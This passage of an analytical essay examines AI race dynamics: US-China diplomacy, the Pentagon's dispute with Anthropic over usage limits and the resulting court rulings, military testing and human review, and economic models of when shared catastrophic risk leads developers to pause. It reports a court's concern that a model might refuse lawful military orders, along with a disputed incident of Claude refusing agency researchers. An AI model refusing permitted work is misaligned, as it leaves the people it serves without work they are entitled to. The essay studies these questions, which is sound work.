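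Later that month, China's president, Xi Jinping, told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, *Always under human control*, 2026). On 23 October Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control and should discuss rules that could apply worldwide (Global Times, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, has urged countries not to form closed blocs in AI (UA.News, *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*).

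Trump's position shifted somewhat in November. After a trip to Asia, he announced on the 20th that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of what they would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them. He likes to call the technology "super intelligence" and added, "Problem is, it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls the guardrails a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China.

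At the same news conference, Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, because he feared China would take the centres over. He said China was second in AI and "there really is no third place", according to the L.A. Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). He also wanted to sell China only older chips, though he worried that China would make its own if it could not buy American ones. He was evidently trying both to stay ahead and to limit some shared danger.

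The two aims are compatible if the guardrails cover only misuse by others, such as terrorists or criminals. A limit on how fast each country develops its most capable systems would be much harder to reconcile with Trump's remarks about winning. It is impossible to say whether the agreement would reduce the pressure to race without knowing which kind of guardrail he and Xi have in mind.

Chinese advisers have been more direct than their government. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, rejected the American executives' call to slow down, saying "Development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on AI strategy, said the pace should depend on evidence and market forces rather than on powerful people with vested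 interests. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports both remarks. Neither man spoke for the government, but their remarks show that people can oppose slowing down without believing in a military race.

Official statements are weak evidence of what either state is doing, since a government that planned to race would still gain from calling for cooperation. The evidence from behaviour is mixed. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But the US government later relaxed its export controls to let Nvidia ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be surprising if it expected AI to decide the next war.

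Rendall and colleagues also find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American actors have built and promoted the story that China is racing almost entirely on their own. Some of those actors are technology companies that would benefit from lighter regulation. But a secret programme would leave few public signs, so this evidence can't rule one out.

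Even if China isn't racing, American fear of a Chinese victory could weaken safety measures in the United States, and American acceleration could then persuade China to accelerate too. In the RAND game, a country accelerates whenever it is sufficiently convinced that its rival will, whether or not the rival had planned to.

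## What armed forces demand from the developers of general systems

Armed forces also put pressure on safety commitments as customers, whether or not AGI would give any state a decisive advantage. When a defence ministry buys a narrow system, the contract specifies the mission. A company that objects to the mission doesn't bid, and the ministry looks for another supplier. A general model comes with a usage policy, which lists what the developer forbids customers to do with it. One line in that policy can restrict intelligence work, planning and weapons at the same time, including missions neither side foresaw when they signed the contract. This gives the ministry a reason to contest the policy itself.

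Usage policies limit what people do with a model, while tests, training and human supervision make the model less likely to fail at a permitted task. An army that dislikes usage limits may still want more testing than a civilian customer would, because a faulty weapon can kill the army's own soldiers. Military demand could therefore weaken limits on use while strengthening measures against accidents.

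### From blanket bans to negotiated limits

Google's first big dispute over military AI concerned a narrow system, the software it supplied to the Pentagon under Project Maven to recognise objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees protested in 2018, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Other companies took over the work, and the Pentagon took no known action against Google.

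Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That month the company dropped the ban on military use, though it still forbade customers to develop weapons or injure people with its models. It said it wanted to allow national security work such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By December it was working with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

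The government is not known to have threatened either company. But each now had a general model that could do an army's office work, programming and analysis, so refusing the military meant giving up far more business than one image-recognition contract. Generality is probably only part of the explanation. The technology industry had also become more willing to do defence work after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the Google executives' argument was about rivalry between countries.

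### The demand for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, made it official policy that his department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

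Anthropic was already in talks with the Pentagon about such a clause. It had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). It also had a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked it to drop all remaining restrictions so that Claude, its general model, could be added to a new platform for military staff. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

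Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He called domestic mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and said that where it was legal, the law had not caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy records of people's movements without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said today's models were not reliable enough to run them, so this limit was partly a measure against accidents. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but it had not accepted.

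Hegseth objected to a supplier having any say. He told Amodei on 24 February that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, later made the same case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, arguing that a vendor with control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly accept that. But Anthropic could not enforce the limits itself, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and could not switch it off.

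### The penalties

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on the 26th and pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, yet Michael wrote to Amodei the next morning that the two sides were "very close".

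Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the agreement was worth at most $200 million, but that Anthropic estimates it lost billions of dollars in business. No court has confirmed that estimate. If it is even roughly right, most of the pressure on Anthropic came from the government's power over its other customers. The sharp contrast with Project Maven doesn't show that the generality of Anthropic's system made the difference, because Google and Anthropic dealt with different administrations.

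Claude's breadth also made it harder to replace. According to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon was using it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and continued to use it in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. When a model does many jobs, both its developer and the military have more to lose from a dispute.

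### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses. The table compares them with the terms Anthropic wanted.

| Issue | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
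| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where the law allows it | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | None for now | The model may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, delivery only through the cloud, OpenAI's own filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

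OpenAI accepted looser wording on weapons but kept stronger means of enforcement. It says its technology may not direct autonomous weapons at all, but the contract prohibits this only where existing rules require human control. The company says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limit. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would have to carry the model on board, and that delivering the model through the cloud prevents this. That argument is convincing for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less so for one that stays connected, or for a distant system that chooses targets and passes them on.

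A few days later, on 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to a clause ruling out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, which was the gap Amodei had pointed out. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. So the Pentagon was willing to put some limits in writing, but it refused to give Anthropic, as a supplier, the right to forbid something the law allowed.

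OpenAI partly agrees that such decisions belong to the state. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (July 2026), it said that democratic institutions should settle many of these questions, and it supported legislation on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A law would bind every supplier. Without one, the Pentagon can replace a developer that refuses, as Hegseth reminded Amodei. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that the Pentagon was also planning to put Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, on its classified and unclassified networks.

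### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. The statute in her case covers sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect.

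The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second statute covers risks from "any person". The majority held that the statute doesn't require bad intent, and thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two pieces of evidence for that fear: Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms.

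There is little evidence of refusals. Lin's order describes what appears to be the same incident with the researchers. In that incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin also noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to the one military operation that an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned. But the appeals court had to decide only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and it gave him more latitude because the case involved national security.

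The ruling may allow the government to exclude any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with military needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. That reasoning isn't specific to AGI, but general models are the products most likely to come with such restrictions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The court had published no decision by early December, so the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic from its contracts, while Lin's injunction blocked the wider ban on doing business with the company.

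Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two limits in the court record. Other parts of the government still want Anthropic's technology. Around the start of December, the company gave vetted cybersecurity teams in the American public sector access to Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that finds security flaws in software, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

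### Weapons that do what they are told

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that commanders need weapons they can rely on. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz have both argued that armed forces have their own reasons to want systems they can predict and control. Scharre led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, and Horowitz oversaw its 2023 revision. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and that the weapons pass rigorous tests under realistic conditions.

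Past accidents support this view. In 2003 highly automated American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. An army bears much of the loss when its weapons kill people on its own side by mistake, unlike a company whose test car kills a stranger.

Both sides in the Anthropic dispute appealed to reliability, but Anthropic worried that Claude would attack the wrong target, while the Pentagon worried that it would refuse a lawful order. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying at the appeal hearing in May, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work." Lifting the limits on use doesn't help a model tell a soldier from a civilian, and it lets the model attempt more tasks where that mistake would be fatal. Training a model never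 to refuse would also remove a possible obstacle to unlawful orders.

Military demand for weaker limits on use can also affect measures against accidents. According to Mondaq, the appeals court thought that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations. Developers use the same training to stop a model from helping criminals and to make it follow people's intentions, so a customer that wants fewer refusals may ask for changes that also make the model less safe in other ways. OpenAI says that it refused to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work, and that some other developers have reduced theirs.

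The evidence on testing is mixed. OpenAI's contract repeats the requirement in Directive 3000.09 to test autonomous systems before deployment. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new version of Claude before approving it for operations, without Anthropic's supervision. In his January strategy, however, Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers" to rapid use. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The directive is Pentagon policy, not statute, so the board could apparently waive parts of it, though there is no public sign that it has.

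He also wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test a general system. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 trials without a single failure. A narrow system with one mission needs one such series. If a general model had 40 missions that all required this reliability, it would need 120,000 trials. Developers also replace old models with new ones, and a successful test of one version doesn't prove that the next is safe. Weapons and targeting need testing on this scale, though many office tasks need far less.

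### Speed and review in current wars

Armies have also cut back human review when using narrow systems. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, although the army knew that the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked each target independently. If the officers were right, the army had weakened its own safeguards, and no developer's usage policy prevented this.

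In Ukraine, electronic jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator. Both armies have therefore developed drones that can steer themselves the last stretch to a target the operator chose. Once the link is gone, the operator can't call off the attack if a civilian appears. These drones need only narrow AI that can follow an object on video, but an army that waits for a safer version will lose more drones, and perhaps more soldiers.

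A general system could put more strain on human review by speeding up several stages of an operation at once. Hegseth's strategy includes Agent Network, a project meant to apply AI agents to everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. An officer who takes ten minutes to check a target can check 48 in an eight-hour day. If AI finds 480 in that time, the army has to hire nine more officers, leave most of the targets alone, or cut each check to one minute. A narrow program such as Lavender can cause this problem at one stage, but a general system could also draft the attack plans and legal assessments that other officers have to check, so they would run short of time too.

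According to Fox News, the US military has confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in the Iran conflict and says that humans made the final decisions. That claim would be true whether they reviewed each target carefully or spent only 20 seconds on it.

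## When a shared danger makes competitors slow down

Greater capability brings danger as well as rewards, though arguments that AGI would strain safety commitments usually start with the rewards. A general system that got out of control could ruin every developer, whoever had built it. Each developer would then have its own reason to keep the most advanced system within safe limits, even if a rival had built it. Competition over narrow AI rarely provides such a reason, because one company's accident usually leaves its rivals in business. When Uber's test car killed a pedestrian, for example, its competitors lost little.

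### When another step is not worth the risk

To work out when this reason is strong enough, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modelled two firms that care only about profit. Each firm keeps improving its technology until it decides to stop for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as the more advanced firm keeps going, a catastrophe could end both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the danger is over, and they keep earning from what they have built.

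Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue for a short time t. If it stops now, it will earn P a year forever, which is worth P/r at a discount rate of r. Continuing would raise all its later profits by a fraction αt, where α is the yearly rate at which its own progress increases them. It would also bring a probability λt of losing everything, where λ is the hazard. The firm's expected value would therefore change by about

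(P/r) × (α − λ) × t.

It continues while α is greater than λ, and stops once the hazard reaches α.

For example, a firm worth $10 billion whose progress raises its profits by 20% a year gains about $167 million in value from one more month of progress. If the hazard is 5% a year, that month also has an expected cost of $42 million, so the firm continues, but at 25% a year the expected cost is $208 million, so it stops.

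As in the other race models, the size of the stakes cancels out. A firm's choice depends on how much the next step adds relative to what the firm already earns, which may be little if its business is very profitable. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, progress reduces the cost of production, and a larger market makes firms stop earlier. Firms in a larger market already earn good margins, so a further cut in costs raises their profits by a smaller percentage.

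When profits grow quickly, however, this rule lets a firm take a shared danger fully into account and still accept a risk that almost anyone else would reject. AI developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year. A firm whose own progress tripled its profits every year would continue until the chance of a catastrophe within a year reached two in three, because a one-in-three chance of tripling its value is worth as much as keeping what it has. Real developers should tolerate less danger than this, because revenue is not profit, some of the growth comes from customers who are only now adopting AI, and owners and staff also value their own lives, which the model leaves out.

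### Stopping together

While both firms are still advancing, each also has to predict what the other will do. Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and that each knows the other is rational. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by 10%. Once the hazard reaches 20%, a firm would stop if its rival had stopped, so either firm can stop without fear that the other will overtake it.

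The two firms still advance further than is good for them. When both advance, each firm's profits grow by only 10% a year, so both would be better off stopping when the hazard reaches 10%. But when the hazard is between 10% and 20%, either firm would keep advancing if its rival stopped, so neither can expect the other to stop just because it does.

The excess can be large if customers strongly prefer the leader. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year. If both firms always had half the market, they would stop after about a year, when the hazard reached 30%. If a firm one year ahead could win 73% of the market, they might continue for three and a half years, until the hazard reached 80%. By their formulas, the chance of a catastrophe before they stopped would then be 78%, compared with 22% if market shares were fixed.

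As in Gan's model, the danger firms accept depends on how much a lead affects their market share, not on the market's total value.

### Keeping pace with safety research

Stopping for good is an extreme choice, because safety research may eventually make further progress safe. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) therefore lets firms slow down, pause and start again. It adds a safety threshold, the highest capability that people know how to handle without risking a catastrophe, which rises at a constant speed g that is slower than the firms' full speed. Firms that race develop at full speed, while firms that pace stay on the threshold as it rises. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm and is zero unless that firm is above the threshold.

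In the simplest version, the hazard is the same at any point above the threshold. As before, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If both firms race from the threshold, their profits grow at the rate α − β until a catastrophe ends them. For each dollar of current yearly profit, a firm is then worth

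1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

If both pace, their profits grow more slowly but they face no hazard, and a firm is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the second denominator is no larger than the first, which means that

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by slowing down together. If the threshold rises half as fast as the firms can develop, and α − β is 10% a year, they give up 5% a year. Pacing is then better for both firms if the hazard of racing is at least 5% a year.

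A firm that slows down alone loses more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress still reduces its profits at the full rate β. If α is 20% and β is 10%, a firm loses 5 percentage points of yearly growth when both slow down and 10 when it slows down alone. These two figures separate three regions. The table gives an example from each, with a discount rate of 15% and values in multiples of a firm's current yearly profit.

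| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Self-sustaining outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 12.5 | 10 | Racing |
| 8% a year | 7.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% a year | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing |

When the hazard is 3%, firms that start even cannot sustain restraint, because each can guarantee itself at least 12.5 by racing, whatever its rival does. That is more than it would get by pacing.

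When the hazard is 8%, both firms would prefer to pace, but they may race anyway. If they are level and one races, the other would fall behind by slowing down and make no one safer, because the hazard depends on whichever firm is ahead. A firm with a small lead could keep the industry safe until its rival caught up, but it would give up 10% a year in growth to avoid a hazard of 8%. Racing is therefore the best reply to a rival that always races. Pacing by both firms can also be stable, because a firm that fell behind would race until it caught up, which limits what the other could gain by pulling ahead.

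When the hazard is 12%, a leader does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does. The two firms can therefore no longer be stuck in a race where both always develop at full speed.

If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. The same three regions then apply.

The heads of two leading developers have described something like the middle region. When an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, he said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world but thought an agreement would be very hard to enforce, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Nobody had offered them such a pause, so neither man risked anything by saying this.

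Firms lose less by slowing down when safety research is faster. If it raised the threshold at 80% of the firms' full speed instead of half, they would lose only 2% a year by slowing down together and 4% by slowing down alone. A hazard of 8% would then be enough to rule out constant racing. But if the hazard starts near zero and grows as firms get further above the threshold, constant racing can persist even when safety research is almost as fast as they are.

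The timing of a slowdown also matters. If firms are already above the threshold, a pause leaves them exposed to the hazard until safety research catches up, and their profits don't grow in the meantime. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, two evenly matched firms facing a hazard of 8% would pause for up to about 2.3 years, but would keep racing if the pause had to be longer. With a hazard of 12%, they would pause for up to 3.9 years. Firms that ignored the threshold for long enough could therefore reach a point where neither wanted to pause.

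A more dangerous technology could thus move an industry from the first region to the second and then to the third. The pressure to race might be greatest for early general systems, which could be valuable without seeming dangerous enough to make anyone slow down. But the industry would move through the regions this way only if the hazard grew faster than the gains from progress. If the hazard and both effects on profits doubled together, the firms would stay in the same region.

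### Danger that outlasts a pause

In the first of the two models, the danger ends when the firms stop. That fits an accident during training, but some dangers last longer. If criminals stole an AI model that could help them build weapons, its developer couldn't remove the danger by halting further training.

Fudenberg and Koh show that a permanent danger changes the decision. A firm that stops still faces the current hazard, so it compares the gain from continuing only with the resulting increase in the hazard. It stops when

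α ≤ (yearly rise in λ) / (r + λ).

Suppose the firm whose progress raises its profits by 20% a year has a discount rate of 15%, and each further year of progress would add 5 percentage points to the hazard. If the hazard is now 5%, the right-hand side is 5/(15 + 5), or 25%, which is more than 20%, so the firm stops. If the hazard is already 25%, the right-hand side is 5/(15 + 25), or 12.5%, which is less than 20%, so the firm continues.

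When stopping would not remove the danger, a firm makes the opposite choices from those it makes when stopping would. A firm that will probably be ruined anyway has little future to protect. Greater danger restrains developers only if their restraint reduces the danger, or if the next step would make things much worse.

The model also assumes that only the most advanced firm creates danger. If a firm just behind the leader were almost as dangerous, one firm's decision to stop would make the industry safer for those that continued. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that this might encourage the others to race for longer, but they haven't proved it.

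### What competitors can see

A firm that stops first depends on its rival finding out, and until then the rival keeps increasing both its lead and the danger. With the same figures as before and a hazard of 25% that ends when both firms stop, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that the firms can keep racing forever if news of a stop takes more than five years on average to reach the rival. At a hazard of 50%, that threshold rises to about 13 years, so slower news is enough to rule out endless racing when the technology is more dangerous.

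The five-year limit depends on fairly slow growth. If profits, hazard and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the limit would be six months. Even when news travels fast enough, each firm would like the other to stop first, because the second to stop gains a small lead while the news is on its way. The firms may therefore continue past the point where they would otherwise have stopped. Faster news leaves less to gain by holding out, so they stop sooner.

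Rivals may also see only the AI models that a company has released. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, a firm can break an agreement to pace by racing in secret, with its new AI models hidden for a fixed time before release. When they appear, the rival starts racing too, but it never closes the gap because it can't develop faster than full speed. The table shows the longest period of secrecy under which pacing can still hold, calculated from their formula using the figures from the three-region table.

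| Hazard above the threshold | Longest delay before release |
|---|---|
| 3% a year | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 5.5% a year | 1 year |
| 6% a year | 2.1 years |
| 8% a year | 8.2 years |
| 12% a year | No limit |

Secrecy does the most harm when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. They assume that an unreleased model earns nothing and endangers nobody. But a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it or using it for research, so the case for inspecting unreleased models is stronger than they calculate.

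Knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing whether it is holding back. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that learning about a rival's capabilities improves safety when the two are far apart and reduces it when they are close. In the Armstrong model, for example, if two teams each consider defeat as bad as disaster, a team that learns it leads by 0.8 can take 80% of full precautions, while one that learns it leads by 0.1 can take only 10%.

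When a race is close and a small lead would decide it, an evaluator might do more good by confirming that each developer is respecting a limit than by publishing a detailed ranking.

The competitor in second place may be harder to restrain than the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state would use a technology before anyone has learned to make it safe. If two states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind holds back unless it catches up with the leader. If they are bitter enemies and the gap is small, the one behind may use the technology before it is safe. A shared danger could therefore restrain two companies that compete for customers but fail to restrain two governments that fear conquest.

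### How much trust restraint needs

Even a firm that could see everything might doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm assigns probability p to its rival being rational and 1 − p to its rival racing forever whatever happens, which makes stopping first risky.

Consider again a hazard of 25% a year and firms that notice immediately when a rival stops. If both race forever, each is worth 3.3 times its current yearly profit. If one stops and the other follows, each is worth 6.7 times that profit. If one stops and the other never does, the one that stopped is worth only 2 times. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile if

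6.7p + 2(1 − p) > 3.3,

which requires p to be more than about 29%. If the news takes six months on average, p has to exceed 36%. At a hazard of 50% a year, the two figures fall to 9% and 13%.

The more dangerous the race, the less trust a firm needs before it will stop first, because when racing means near-certain ruin, even a small chance that the rival will follow is worth taking. Even perfect monitoring can't completely replace trust. A firm that learned instantly of its rival's decision would still race if it was almost certain that the rival would never stop.

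Trust above the minimum doesn't guarantee restraint. With a hazard of 25%, six-month news and p at 60%, two rational firms might still race forever, although Fudenberg and Koh's formula caps the probability of this at 14%. If one firm is determined to race, the other's restraint only postpones the catastrophe or leaves the rival to cause it. A developer can build trust by pausing when doing so sets it back and others can verify the pause, so the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 may have built trust as well as affecting their own research.

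Faster news can also make cooperation harder. Suppose two distrustful firms plan to stop on the same day. Each is tempted to continue until it sees that the other has stopped, and faster news makes this less risky by shortening the wait. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard is 100% a year, meaning a 63% chance of catastrophe within a year, and each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 years, the firms can still agree to stop together. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they race until catastrophe in every equilibrium. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and restraint is possible again. Somewhat better monitoring could therefore do harm if news still took more than about seven months.

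### When shared ruin cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), a new draft of *The Suicide Region*, argues the opposite, that no shared catastrophe, however large, will deter competitors in a race that has already begun.

In his model, two countries can each deploy AGI first, at a cost I. The system works safely with probability π and then creates value V, of which the country that came second gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country D. The expected payoffs are

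first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The same loss, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. It cancels out when a country subtracts one line from the other to decide whether to go first, so its size doesn't affect the decision.

The table shows an invented case in which the winner takes everything, the system has a 50% chance of working, V is $100 billion and I is $10 billion. The last column is not part of Tan's comparison.

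| Cost of a catastrophe to each country | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300bn | −$110bn | −$150bn | $0 |
| $3,000bn | −$1,460bn | −$1,500bn | $0 |

In both rows, a country does $40 billion better by deploying first than by letting its rival do so, even though it expects a large loss either way. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which countries deploy at an expected loss. It covers any system worth between $20 billion and $320 billion in the first row, and extends to just over $3 trillion in the second. A worse catastrophe thus leaves the countries' behaviour unchanged but makes more of the deployments irrational for the world.

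Tan's algebra is right, but his result depends on what he assumes about the rival. He compares deploying first only with letting the rival deploy, not with both holding back. He defends this by saying he is describing a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. In the RAND game, by contrast, each country can still choose to be careful, and a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable.

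The assumption has to be almost exactly true for the conclusion to hold. Suppose a country sees a probability q that its rival will also hold back if it does, in which case nobody deploys. Waiting is then the better choice if

q > (πV − I) / ((1 − π)D).

In the first row of the table, q has to be more than 27%, but in the second, where the catastrophe is ten times worse, it only has to be more than 2.7%. The danger no longer cancels out, and a larger danger favours restraint, as it does for Fudenberg and Koh. Tan himself says nuclear deterrence works this way. A state that doesn't strike first can avoid the war altogether, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

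He also assumes that waiting doesn't make the system safer at the moment of decision. Elsewhere in the model, the chance of success rises with the time spent on safety research, but he compares going first and going second at the same date, so a country that delays gains nothing from a few more months of testing. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, a leader that slows down at the threshold does gain a period of safety, and when the hazard is high enough, slowing down is worthwhile even if the rival keeps racing.

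Which picture is more realistic probably depends on the time left before a decisive deployment. Over several years, competitors can watch one another, slow down a little and see what happens. In the last days, a rival may have no time to notice restraint and return it, so Tan's assumptions become more plausible. Tan is more optimistic about earlier periods, and expects the leader to take its time if reliable monitoring shows that a rival is far from success. But a country could also learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose, and might then rush out an unsafe system.

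Tan would therefore combine monitoring with a promise to share the winner's gains. Under his formula, the loser in the first row would have to receive 48% of the system's value for the two competing countries to delay deployment as long as their joint interest required. A country that expects to win would be giving up a lot by promising that share.

Overconfidence makes his result worse. Both countries can believe their own system is the safer one, though at least one of them has to be wrong. If a country believes its own system has a 50% chance of working and its rival's only 40%, it sees a greater risk of catastrophe in letting the rival go first. This raises the advantage of going first from $40 billion to $70 billion in the first row and to $340 billion in the second. Here a larger catastrophe does affect the decision, but it speeds up the race.

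Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of several company heads. Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. By the same reasoning, a developer that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to let the rival go first, but few developers describe a competitor as more careful.

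### When a competitor doubts the danger

In all these models, the competitors agree on how dangerous the technology is. Real developers have to estimate the hazard and act on their estimates. The firm that stops at a hazard of 25% would carry on if it believed the figure was 5%, even if it could see everything its rivals were doing.

When several companies compete, the least worried one can set the pace. Suppose five companies judge the danger independently, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to race. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 67%. The other four may then decide that their own restraint achieves little. A rival that sincerely doubts the danger affects them in the same way as Fudenberg and Koh's irrational firm, which never stops. So a company that fully believes in the danger might still race because it thinks a rival doesn't share that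 belief.

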